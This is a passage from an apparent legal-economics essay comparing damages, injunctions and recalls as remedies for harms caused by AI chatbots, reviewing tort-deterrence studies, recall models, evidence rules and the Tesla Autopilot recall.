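Most of these models treat the available fixes as given, so they leave out part of the incentive to look for new ones. Suppose no fix exists yet, but research might produce one costing $4 million a year. A developer paying $10 million in annual damages would gain $6 million a year from the fix. A developer under an order to halt would gain $46 million a year, because it could reopen. On these figures, the halt creates a much stronger reason to do safety research, which is roughly what Judge Jasen expected from a deadline in *Boomer*. But until the research succeeds, the halt also deprives society of a service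 worth $40 million a year net of the harm. The remedy that produces the most safety investment is therefore not always the one economists would choose. The economic models also tend to assume that a company chooses its level of care before any accident, but a developer can change an AI model after release. Economists have studied that kind of choice mainly through product recalls.

Delay weakens damages further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. If the developer's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, $10 million payable in ten years without interest is worth about $3.9 million today, slightly less than the cost of the fix. They add that a long lawsuit is itself expensive, so the prospect of one can also encourage caution. The developer pays most of that cost well before any judgment.

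Uncertainty about which remedy a court will choose also affects incentives. A company can plan for a 30 percent chance of an injunction, so the remedies scholar Emily Sherwin, whom Bray quotes, seems to go too far when she argues that this uncertainty prevents property and liability rules from working as incentives before a court has decided the case. The models usually compare a situation where damages are certain with one where an injunction is certain, while real developers face some chance of each. Their response also depends on how many injured users collect and what a fix actually costs, and the models take both figures as given.

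## Statistical and field studies of the two remedies

The chatbot example assumed that one injured user in five collects damages, but the measured share in American medicine is much smaller. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, report that only 2 to 3 percent of victims of negligent medical errors file a claim, and that about half of those who file receive money. On these figures, at most about one negligent injury in 67 leads to payment. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule for punitive damages, courts would have to multiply every award by at least 67, far more than American courts allow.

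The same review describes a laboratory experiment by Eisenberg and Engel (2014). Students played a game in which everyone gained if all contributed to a common good, and players could claim damages from those who harmed them. Awards equal to the harm did not stop cooperation from declining. Damages helped only when claims were likely enough to succeed or when the experimenters tripled the award. Students in a laboratory are a poor proxy for a company's board, but the result matches the prediction of the theory of the multiplier.

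### Hospital safety after caps on damages

Many American states have capped noneconomic damages (awards for pain, suffering and similar losses). California set its cap at $250,000 in 1975. If the prospect of damages makes hospitals more careful, patients should suffer more avoidable injuries after a state adopts a cap.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable safety incidents in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, describes the study's design and the size of the effect, based on a 2020 draft. The study used hospital discharge records from 31 states between 1999 and 2010. Five of those states adopted caps during the period, and the others served as a comparison. Because each kind of safety incident is rare, the study pooled 22 kinds. After the caps,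 malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31 percent, and preventable incidents rose by 16 percent compared with the other states.

An effect of that size is surprising when so few victims collect. One possible reason is that lawsuits harm doctors in ways insurance doesn't cover. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, point out that doctors are usually insured against the payment but not against the stress, lost time and damage to their reputation. The study's main weakness is that only five states changed their law, so anything else that happened to hospitals in those states at about the same time could distort the estimate.

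Most other research on malpractice finds less evidence that limiting liability harms patients. In a review funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, Courtemanche and Garuccio examined more than 100 findings on limits to malpractice liability and concluded that caps generally had not worsened patients' outcomes, though they cite Zabinski and Black's finding that non-fatal incidents rose while deaths did not change. Needleman, who wants California to change its cap, draws the opposite lesson from an earlier review of 37 studies. Most of those studies found no statistically significant link between liability and quality of care, but Needleman notes that the estimates in all but one of the studies of tort reform were consistent with worse care after the reform, and that many samples were too small to detect a real effect. His statistical point is sound, and pooling the incidents gave Zabinski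 and Black a better chance of detecting an effect than most, but theirs is still one study against many that found no significant effect.

A cap is also a weak test of how liability affects care, because hospitals still pay for lost earnings and medical costs. American military hospitals come closer to having no liability, since active-duty patients there cannot sue. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that this immunity reduced spending on inpatients and had no detectable effect on birth outcomes.

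Van Rooij and Brownlee compared reviews of research on several kinds of liability and found a clear effect in only one of them.

| Liability for | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical malpractice | Care with and without limits on damages | Mostly no change in quality |
| Car accidents | Ordinary liability and no-fault insurance, under which drivers are not liable | Six studies found 2 to 15 percent more fatal accidents under no-fault; five found no effect |
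| Defective products | Mixed historical and statistical evidence | Too little to draw a conclusion |
| Pollution | Mixed historical and statistical evidence | No conclusive sign of deterrence |
| Directors' decisions that cost shareholders money | Companies with more and less liability insurance for directors | Insured directors took more risks |

The result for directors may not show that insurance caused the risk-taking, because directors who already plan to take risks have more reason to buy insurance. If insurance did cause it, one plausible explanation is that shareholders can see their loss in the share price and know whom to sue, which is seldom true of patients.

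### Small aircraft after 1994

In 1994 Congress barred most product-liability claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. The law immediately applied to about 65 percent of the fleet. It lets researchers study how careful users are, a factor the chatbot example left out.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, start from a model in which both the owner and the manufacturer can prevent a crash. The manufacturer pays a share of the loss from a crash in damages, and the owner bears the rest. If they split the loss equally, each gets half the benefit of its own precautions and takes too few. Full liability gives the manufacturer the right incentive and the owner none, and no liability does the reverse. Shifting liability from one to the other could therefore raise or lower the number of accidents.

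A manufacturer makes most of its safety choices when it designs an aircraft, so it could do little to change a plane's safety when the plane turned 18. Any sudden change in accidents at that age should therefore come from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok drew 20,000 aircraft from federal records covering 1982 to 2003, oversampling those that had crashed and then weighting the sample to match the whole fleet. Once the manufacturer's liability for an aircraft ended, its owners flew it less, and less often at night, and they wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

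In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, a 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, Tabarrok reports a finding he and a coauthor published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* that ending manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent, largely because people flew less. The estimate covers only the care that owners and pilots took. It cannot show that manufacturers would have designed safe aircraft without the threat of damages, because they had designed the aircraft nearly two decades before the liability ended.

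Liability can also affect safety through prices. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that liability expenses in the aircraft industry rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90 percent fall in sales of new aircraft to that rise. Owners kept flying older planes, and they estimate that the aging of the fleet increased the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent. Higher prices also pushed some buyers toward home-built planes, which crash more often. The link between liability expenses and sales is the weakest part of the argument, because sales could have fallen for other reasons in the same decade.

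Rubin and Shepherd (2007) found a similar pattern across the whole economy. They studied accidental deaths, excluding those involving motor vehicles, in American states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000, and estimated that the reforms together were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths. Cheaper medicines and safety equipment could explain part of this, as could people taking more care of themselves. One type of reform, which let courts consider payments the victim received from other sources such as health insurance, was associated with more deaths. States choose when to pass such laws, and accidents have many causes, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the sharp cut-off at 18 years.

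### Research spending and the direction of innovation

A company that faces damages can spend more on making its product safer, or it can stop making the product. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s by their spending on liability and on research. They estimated that average liability costs raised research spending, relative to company size, by 15 percent. The effect was positive at low and moderate levels of liability but negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to design out dangers. But the study compared different companies at one time. Companies that do a lot of research also sell more untried products, which may attract more claims, so the research could be causing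 the liability.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have looked for outside events that changed the risk of lawsuits. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses the 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, whose jaw implants had failed badly. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money than Vitek. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also targeted suppliers. Large chemical companies then began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

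Galasso and Luo compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. American companies' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so falling demand for implants is unlikely to explain the result. DuPont's own patenting did not decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not help design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. The study's main limit is that patent counts measure inventions and do not show whether patients were safer, since some of the lost implants might have been dangerous.

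Their second study, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), seems to point the other way. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that wrong settings on its CT scanners had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. After wide press coverage, patents for controlling or reducing radiation more than doubled relative to patents on other features of the same kinds of machine. The new features included simple alerts and a revived method of building images that needed much less radiation, which manufacturers had long ignored because it was slower and produced worse pictures. Part of the measured increase could reflect a fall in the comparison patents, but the result held when Galasso and Luo used other comparison groups.

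Liability law did not change in the scanner case, so the two cases do not show damages working in one industry and failing in another. Patients and hospitals came to see the scanners as more dangerous. Hospitals ordered fewer high-radiation procedures and became more willing to replace their scanners, so manufacturers could earn money by offering safer ones. DuPont had no such opportunity. Implants brought in a small part of its revenue, and it did not design them, so the cheapest response to the risk of lawsuits was to stop supplying the material.

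In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against the companies that designed the product, whose position is closer to that of an AI developer. They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the companies being sued were about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Their applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and their patenting did not slow. The devices they introduced during and after litigation were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by the safety content of their patents.

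Evidence law may explain part of the delay. A redesign can help a plaintiff argue that the original design was defective, and states differ on when a jury may hear about the redesign. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. Damages can encourage a safer design in the long run while giving a company a reason to postpone it. The sample covers only large companies and mass lawsuits, so the findings may not apply to a start-up facing a single claim.

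### The "uneasy case" against product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that damages may add little for many widely sold products, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators ban the worst of them. They cite studies of several such products. They weigh this small benefit against legal expenses that average more than a dollar for every dollar a victim receives through the courts.

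Their cost figure changes the chatbot example. Suppose the fix costs $12 million a year, the harm is $10 million, and compensating victims takes another $10 million in legal expenses, which the two sides split equally. Leaving the chatbot alone now costs the developer $15 million, so the developer makes the fix. This is also better for society, which would otherwise lose $20 million. Legal expenses can make damages and an order to change lead to the same decision. If the fix cost $18 million, the developer would keep paying damages instead, and legal expenses would equal the compensation victims received.

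Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that Polinsky and Shavell had not come close to proving their claim, even if safety and compensation were all that mattered. They added that the argument left out other benefits of letting injured people sue. In a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell said their aim was more modest: to unsettle the common view among judges and scholars that product liability is clearly good policy.

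Much of this disagreement is about which side has the burden of proof. Studies too weak to detect a deterrent effect cannot show that there is none, and to that extent the research supports Goldberg and Zipursky. But it doesn't prove that damages make products safer, and the legal expenses are real whichever side is right.

Polinsky and Shavell also accept that liability may be worthwhile where market forces and regulation are weak. The scanner study suggests that the market can respond quickly when a danger is well publicized and falls on the customer's own patients. It should respond less well when a chatbot helps someone defraud a stranger, because the stranger was never a customer. American regulation of AI models is also much less extensive than regulation of medical devices or aircraft. By Polinsky and Shavell's test, damages for harm that AI models cause to people who aren't customers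 are more likely to be worthwhile than damages for harm from most consumer goods.

### Whether people bargain after an injunction

Research on injunctions has focused more on bargaining and licensing than on safety. For *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?* (1999), Ward Farnsworth interviewed the lawyers from 20 nuisance cases in which a court had granted or refused an injunction after full litigation. The parties had not bargained after judgment in any of the cases, and the lawyers did not think they would have if the other side had won. The lawyers blamed hostility between the neighbors and a distaste for trading such rights for cash.

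The sample is only twenty cases, and the evidence is lawyers' recollections. The people most willing to make a deal had probably settled before judgment and so were not in the sample. Still, the result gives judges reason to doubt that the parties will bargain their way out of an order to halt that proves too harsh. A parent whose child has died after talking to a chatbot is likely to feel at least as strongly as a neighbor annoyed by noise.

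Companies with purely commercial interests are more willing to bargain. In 2006 Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, paid $612 million to settle a case with a patent owner that had threatened to shut down the BlackBerry network. Many people saw the payment as a windfall for the patent owner. The Supreme Court decided *eBay* a few months later.

### Patent disputes after eBay

After *eBay* made injunctions harder to get, patent law became a rough test of what defendants do when they expect to face only damages. Barnett and Kappos, in *Restoring Deterrence*, argue that many defendants came to treat infringement as a rational business strategy. Suppose a license would cost $10 million, and a company that infringes has a 40 percent chance of invalidating the patent. If it loses, it pays about what the license would have cost, so its expected payment is $6 million. Leaving interest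 aside, infringing is cheaper than licensing if the lawsuit costs less than $4 million, and the company can use the technology during the lawsuit.

Patent law allows a judge to triple the damages, which would remove the advantage. Barnett and Kappos report that judges seldom used this power even before *eBay*. Only 12 percent of fully tried infringement cases from 1983 to 1999 ended in increased damages. They want courts to apply a multiplier routinely when an injunction is unlikely, which would serve much the same purpose as Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier.

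As evidence that companies use patented technology first and litigate later, Barnett and Kappos offer case studies of selected disputes over patents that a device must use to meet a technical standard. Owners of those patents have almost no chance of an injunction. The cases show that some well-funded companies do this, but because Barnett and Kappos selected the disputes, the cases cannot show how common the practice is or how much of it *eBay* caused.

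Other research suggests that the general claim is too strong. In *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016), Christopher Seaman studied contested requests for permanent injunctions in the seven and a half years after the decision. Patent owners who competed with the infringer still won an injunction in the great majority of cases, while owners who did not compete usually failed. A company that copied a rival therefore could not count on paying damages and continuing to infringe. In *Roadblock to Innovation* (2021), Filippo Mezzanotti compared companies by how exposed they had been to patent lawsuits. After *eBay*, innovation increased at the more exposed companies relative to the others, which suggests that the threat of an injunction had been discouraging useful investment. Some companies may still have exploited the new rule, but his finding counts against the idea that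 making injunctions harder to get mainly rewarded infringers at the expense of innovation.

Patent damages are supposed to approximate a price the owner would have accepted, but there is no such price for encouraging a customer's suicide. AI defendants are still in a similar position to patent defendants while a case is pending. A developer keeps its revenue from an unsafe feature during the lawsuit unless a court grants a preliminary injunction.

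### Applying the results to software its maker can update

None of these researchers measured what an AI developer spends on safety, and none compared damages with an injunction for the same harm. Their results apply to AI developers only to the extent that those developers resemble hospitals, aircraft makers or chemical suppliers.

AI developers differ most from aircraft makers in how much control they keep over a product after releasing it. When a plane crashes 20 years after its sale, damages cannot change its design, and the cost ends up in the price of new planes. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the model for every user at once and withdraw an old version when a safer one is ready. Damages for this year's injuries can therefore influence the model people are already using, and old, less safe versions remaining in use are much less of a danger. That advantage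 disappears once people have downloaded a model to their own computers. If liability makes the large companies' chatbots expensive or overcautious, some users will also move to downloadable models with fewer safeguards, the equivalent of home-built planes.

Users' own care probably matters less than it did for pilots. Pilots decide whether to fly at night, whereas a distressed teenager can do little to make a chatbot safer. But a business that gives an AI agent access to its customers' accounts has more control over the risk, as a pilot does. If the developer always paid for the agent's mistakes, the business would have less reason to limit what the agent could do.

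The implant study is the most worrying precedent for companies that build products on someone else's model. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where a large supplier might refuse to serve its riskiest customers. A developer that earns little from small mental-health companies could cut them off after one large judgment, as the chemical companies did with implant makers. Unlike DuPont, the developer could adapt its own model to the use in question, but whether it would do so depends on how much revenue it expects from those customers.

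Over seven years of lawsuits, a developer would normally replace its model several times, so it could not freeze the design until the cases ended. But its lawyers might still advise against adding the safeguard that the plaintiffs say was missing, in case a jury took it as an admission. A court order to add the safeguard avoids this problem, because complying with the order is not an admission.

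## Product recalls, from cars to driving software

In the summer of 2000, two customers told the retailer Williams-Sonoma that they could not turn off the propane on a small grill it sold. Nobody had been hurt. The company used credit-card records to reach nearly 1,000 buyers, offered each a full $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two of the grills. BernzOMatic's 1987 recall of a gas heater was much less successful. Almost 40 people had already died from the heater's fumes. The company offered $250 for each heater, which had cost $35, but an estimated 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters stayed in use.

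Spier (2011) uses these cases to introduce an economic model of recalls in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*. A recall repairs, replaces or withdraws a product that users already have, so it is the closest precedent for changing an AI model after release.

### The decision after the sale

In Spier's model, a manufacturer learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it. Each owner knows how much she values the product but not how dangerous it is. The manufacturer does not know how much each owner values the product, and a court sees only the injuries.

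Suppose a company has sold 1,000 heaters and learns that continued use will cause an average of $200 of harm per owner. The amounts that owners value continued use at are spread evenly between $100 and $300. The 500 owners who value it at less than $200 should stop using the heater, and the other 500 should keep using it. If they do, society saves an average of $50 for each owner who stops, or $25,000 in total, less the cost of contacting all 1,000 owners.

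Without liability, the company has no financial reason to contact anyone, and the owners keep using their heaters without knowing about the danger. Under strict liability, the company will pay $200 for each heater that stays in use, so it gains by buying heaters back for less. But owners who expect full compensation for any injury have no reason of their own to stop using a heater, so they return it only if the company offers more than it is worth to them.

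The company's best offer is $150, which 250 owners accept. Raising the offer to $151 would attract five more owners and save the company about $250 in damages, but it would also cost an extra $250 on the owners who would have accepted $150 anyway. In general, if *h* is the expected harm per unit, *G(p)* is the share of owners who accept a price *p*, and *g(p)* is the density of owners who are just willing to accept it, the company chooses the price at which

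(h − p) g(p) = G(p).

That price is always below *h*, because the company is the only buyer with liability to avoid and can use its bargaining power. Too many owners therefore keep their dangerous heaters.

The company also recalls too rarely. Its buyback saves it $50 on each of 250 heaters, or $12,500. If contacting the owners costs $20,000, the company won't recall the heaters, although a well-run recall would be worth $25,000 to society. The company ignores the part of the benefit that goes to owners who would have accepted less than $150.

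Spier finds that the post-sale duty to warn, a form of negligence, can correct both errors. The company is liable only if it fails to give a warning that would have been worth its cost. In the example, the company would face $200,000 in damages if it didn't warn owners, so it spends the $20,000 to warn them. Once warned, owners bear their own losses, and the 500 who value the heater at less than $200 stop using it.

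To apply this rule, a court would have to know what the manufacturer knew, how much owners valued the product, and what it would have cost to reach them. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions" and treats strict liability as a workable second best, because the court needs to observe only the harm.

### Why better repair can mean less care before release

Spier then lets the manufacturer spend money before the sale to make a dangerous defect less likely. A company that can limit the damage later gains less from preventing the defect in the first place. If *e* is the spending, *π(e)* the probability of a dangerous product, *h₀* the average harm from one and *B* the net benefit of whatever buyback or warning follows, the company minimizes

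e + π(e)(h₀ − B).

A larger *B* makes prevention less valuable. *B* is largest under a duty to warn, smaller under strict liability, and zero under no liability, so spending before the sale is lowest under a duty to warn, higher under strict liability, and highest under no liability.

The table continues the heater example but lowers the cost of contacting the owners to $5,000, so that the company also chooses a buyback under strict liability. The last two columns show how much the company gains from reducing the chance of a defect by one percentage point.

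| Rule | Owners who stop using the heater | Gain if buyers can see the safety spending | Gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | 250 | about $1,860 | about $1,930 |
| Duty to warn | 500 | $1,800 | $50 |

The third column shows the reason for Spier's surprising result that a company with no liability spends the most on safety before the sale. Buyers know that nobody will warn or compensate them, so they pay extra for a heater they can see is safer. The duty to warn still gives the best outcome overall, because fewer people keep using dangerous heaters.

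This result depends on buyers observing the spending, and the fourth column is closer to an AI developer's position. A chatbot's users cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested it, so they will not pay more for additional testing. Under a duty to warn, the developer could then release a poorly tested model, discover the danger, issue a warning and escape liability for later harm. Spier accepts that the duty to warn gives at best weak incentives in that situation, and suggests adding mandatory testing or liability for carelessness before the sale. A distressed teenager may not act on a warning, which makes it an even weaker substitute for safe design.

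Chen and Hua (2012), in *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, add the effect of liability on sales. Heavier liability makes a company repair more defects after the sale, which reduces the return on preventing them (the substitution effect). But buyers are also more willing to purchase a product whose maker will compensate them, and a company that sells more units earns more from each improvement in design (the output effect). Together, the two effects can make spending before the sale first rise with liability and then fall.

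For example, suppose a $1 million redesign would save a company $4 per unit in later losses. With sales of 200,000 units, the redesign saves $800,000, so the company doesn't make it. If liability raises sales to 300,000 units, the redesign saves $1.2 million, so the company makes it. If still heavier liability leads the company to repair nearly every defect after the sale, the redesign might save only $3 per unit, or $900,000 on 300,000 units, and the company wouldn't make it.

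In *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability*, an earlier version of the paper, Chen and Hua (2010) find that full liability tends to be best for society when a defect could cause consumers large losses, while partial liability can be better for smaller losses. Their result supports full damages for the most serious injuries from AI models, even if developers respond partly by relying on later repairs.

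The substitution effect is likely to be strong for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can change it cheaply after release. The output effect may be weak, since few people choose a free chatbot because its developer would compensate them. A developer facing heavier damages may therefore spend more on monitoring and quick fixes and less on testing before release. That works tolerably well for a falsehood the developer can correct in a day, but not for a failure that kills someone the first time it happens.

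### When a recall looks like a confession

In both models, liability gives a company a reason to repair. Ben-Shahar (2005) argues in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* that it can instead discourage recalls. A recall prevents future injuries, but past victims can also learn from it what may have hurt them, and it encourages juries to treat the product as defective from the start. Bayer faced close to 15,000 lawsuits within a year of withdrawing its cholesterol drug Baycol, having faced none before.

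In his model, a manufacturer learns that its product may be harmful, with probability *q*. If the product is harmful, each injured user suffers a loss of *H*, but only a fraction *π* of those injuries come from the product; the other users would have been injured anyway. The product is worth *V* to each buyer. The manufacturer should recall it if

V < πqH.

If it keeps quiet, it expects to pay for the fraction *π* of past and future injuries. If it recalls the product, it avoids the future injuries, but every past victim sues and wins, including those whose injuries had another cause. When past sales are *α* times current sales, the manufacturer recalls the product only if

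V < [π − α(1 − π)]qH.

If a product has a 50 percent chance of being harmful, the possible loss is $1,000, and the product causes 80 percent of injuries, the manufacturer should recall it when it is worth less than $400 to a buyer. But if past sales equal current sales, the manufacturer recalls it only when it is worth less than $300. The threshold falls to $100 when past sales are three times current sales, and at four times the manufacturer never recalls the product. A company that delays a recall therefore finds it harder to make one later. It also has less reason to research the danger, because it would not act on bad news.

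Ben-Shahar considers several remedies. Courts could multiply damages against companies that failed to recall, or reduce them for companies that did, but either adjustment requires a good estimate of *π*, which courts seldom have. A simpler remedy, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, is already in force, and most states have copied it in some form. It bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after her injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If the rule kept the number of successful claims from rising after a recall, the manufacturer's threshold in the example would return to $400.

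The rule against using later repairs as evidence has limits. A jury may never hear about the recall, but victims and their lawyers will, and some will find other evidence. Judges can also admit a later repair for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it. Some states do not apply the rule in product cases. Kentucky's highest court noted in *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment Co* (Johnstone, 2003) that plaintiffs in such cases there could use later repairs as evidence.

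Ben-Shahar's paper, a preliminary draft, assumes that recalls bring a flood of lawsuits and doesn't estimate how much this delays them. Baycol shows that such a flood can happen, but not that the prospect of one made Bayer wait. Some legal pressure also favors quick recalls. Spier mentions Jewel Companies, which avoided punitive damages over a salmonella outbreak partly because it had recalled its products immediately.

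The evidence rule suits a hosted AI model fairly well, because a developer that changes its chatbot after a user's death is making the kind of repair the rule covers. But the rule protects only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If a developer fixed its hosted model in May and an old copy hurt someone in June, that person could tell the jury about the fix.

### Who can order a recall

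American law requires warnings after a sale much more readily than recalls. Courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) makes a seller liable if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning after the sale. Four conditions must hold:

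- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people at risk and reasonably assume that they don't know of the danger;
- it can get a warning to them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

Spier reports that more than 30 states have adopted some version of this duty.

Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government specifically ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or if the seller began a recall voluntarily. Even then, the seller is liable only if it failed to use reasonable care in carrying out the recall. Bexis (2024), writing on the Drug and Device Law blog, lists decisions from most of the country that refused to recognize any wider duty. The products involved range from pacemaker-style medical devices to forklifts,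 toasters and a crossbow. Bexis is a defense lawyer who represents manufacturers, but the Restatement and the state supreme courts cited in the list support the main point.

The Restatement opposes a general duty to recall mainly because of cost. Manufacturers often redesign products to make them safer, and if every improvement created a duty to recall the older version, they would face "incalculable costs". The Restatement also considers agencies better at gathering data about a recall's effects. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Gregory v Cincinnati Inc* (1995) involved a metalworking press built in 1964 that injured a worker in 1986. The majority added that evidence about what a company did years later could distract a jury from whether the original design was reasonable.

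In *Ostendorf*, Clark Equipment had built a forklift in 1980 without a driver restraint, which industry standards did not then require. In 1983 it developed a safety seat with a restraint and offered to install it free on older forklifts. Clark claimed to have mailed a notice to Delta Air Lines, which denied receiving one. In 1994 the forklift tipped over and pinned a Delta employee's foot. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that Clark had no duty to upgrade a product that was not defective when sold. If the lack of a restraint had already made the forklift defective in 1980, the employee could recover under ordinary product law without a new duty.

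A few courts have gone further, often for products such as aircraft parts, where a defect directly endangers lives. An Arizona court recognized a duty to upgrade a mining shovel because the company had sold only 120 and could easily have fixed them or warned the buyers. In Texas, a service station authorized by Bell Helicopter bought back a helicopter, knew it needed an improved tail rotor, and resold it without one. The court held Bell responsible for the crash that followed. The Kentucky court distinguished that case because Clark never regained control of its forklift.

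A developer that hosts its own model keeps control of it. The developer also supplies the model anew every day, so a plaintiff could argue that the time of sale is the day she used the model and that the latest safeguards set the standard. Courts need not accept this argument, but it would avoid most of the difficulty that arose in *Ostendorf* because the forklifts were 14 years old.

Injured people have also asked judges to order recalls. In *In Re Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc* (Barker, 2001), drivers asked a federal court to make the companies recall or replace Firestone tires suspected of causing fatal crashes, and to make Ford recall its Explorers. Judge Barker dismissed the request, though claims for damages could continue. She held that federal law displaced court-ordered recalls under state law, because Congress had given the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) detailed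 powers over vehicle recalls, including the power to decide that a defect was too minor to need one, and a court's order could conflict with the agency's decisions. The plaintiffs replied that people were dying while the agency deliberated. Barker acknowledged the "moral force" of that argument but thought the remedy for a slow agency lay with the agency and Congress. She could find only one case in which a court had ordered a fix for a vehicle defect, a California ruling against Ford from 2000. She sent the question for immediate appeal because other judges might reasonably disagree.

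General Motors won a similar dispute in 2014, after it had recalled more than 2.6 million cars whose ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags. A Texas couple asked a federal court to make GM tell every owner to stop driving the recalled cars. In *Silvas et al v. General Motors, LLC* (Ramos, 2014), the judge refused because NHTSA was already supervising the recall and knew more about it, and the couple had not asked the agency for the warning. She was also not persuaded that the couple's own rights depended on how GM conducted the recall toward other owners, an obstacle similar to the one in *Lyons*. Some other federal courts have declined to defer to NHTSA, mainly when the agency had no open proceeding on the same defect.

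No federal agency has comparable recall powers over general-purpose AI models, so a judge asked to order a change to a chatbot cannot refuse for the reason Barker gave or wait for an expert agency to act. The Restatement's objection about cost is much weaker for a hosted model, because the developer doesn't have to find its old products one by one. The Restatement's other objection still applies, because a judge would know less than a specialist regulator about whether a proposed change would do more harm than good.

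Agencies rarely need to issue formal orders. According to research that Spier cites, manufacturers initiate about 80 percent of American car recalls and NHTSA the rest. Manufacturers are more likely to initiate cheap recalls, while the government tends to initiate large ones. This fits the model's prediction that companies will recall too rarely if left alone. An older study of drug and car recalls found that the companies' share prices fell by much more than the recalls themselves cost, though later researchers criticized the study. If the finding is right, damage to reputation gives companies a further reason to prevent defects, but also a reason to avoid announcing them.

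### How many products actually get repaired

Even an ordered recall does not guarantee a repair. American manufacturers recalled almost 19 million cars in 2002, one in eleven on the road. Spier cites a *Consumer Reports* estimate that about a third of recalled vehicles are never fixed. In 2015, NHTSA estimated that about a quarter go unrepaired.

Recalls of household products do much worse than car recalls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65 percent of recalled items overall, but only about 6 percent of those that had already reached consumers. Most of the corrected items were still in warehouses and shops. A recall of a $15 toy depends on parents hearing about it and caring enough to send the toy back, and manufacturers seldom know who bought one. Car makers have registration records, and Williams-Sonoma had its customers' card details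 and fewer than 1,000 people to reach.

Wireless software updates remove much of this difficulty. The owner does not have to visit a dealer, and the manufacturer can see which cars have installed the update. In the heater example, the cost of reaching the owners would fall from $20,000 to almost nothing, and the company would make many repairs it would otherwise skip. NHTSA treats an update that fixes a safety defect as a recall, even if it is sent wirelessly. But a high completion rate, which measures only installation, does not show that the update solves the problem, as the largest recall of this kind illustrates.

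### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autosteer, a feature of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, keeps the car in its lane while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but accepted a recall on the ground that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent driver misuse.

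The repair was a free update sent to the cars. It made the visual warnings more prominent and made Autosteer easier to turn on and off. It also added checks on the driver's attention when Autosteer was in use away from controlled-access highways or when the car was approaching traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose the feature.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the repair was adequate. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes before the recall in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It now had reports of crashes in updated cars, and its early tests of the repair raised concerns. Part of the repair required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. In May the agency told Tesla it had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update.

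Twenty crashes among 2 million cars do not show that the repair failed, because some drivers will crash with any system. To measure the repair's effect, NHTSA would need the number of miles driven with Autosteer before and after the update. NHTSA's criticism of the optional settings is stronger because it does not depend on crash counts. Careless drivers can turn off an optional safeguard, so it will mostly protect drivers who were already careful.

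The recall resembles an injunction more than damages. NHTSA could have sought a formal order if Tesla had refused, and Tesla had to change the software for all owners, including those who had never complained. But Tesla designed the remedy itself and left Autosteer available on ordinary roads. A developer ordered to "fix" its chatbot's conversations about suicide could similarly add a warning that users can dismiss. To prevent that, the order would have to specify a result, such as a maximum rate at which the chatbot encourages self-harm in a set of test conversations.

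### The Benavides verdict

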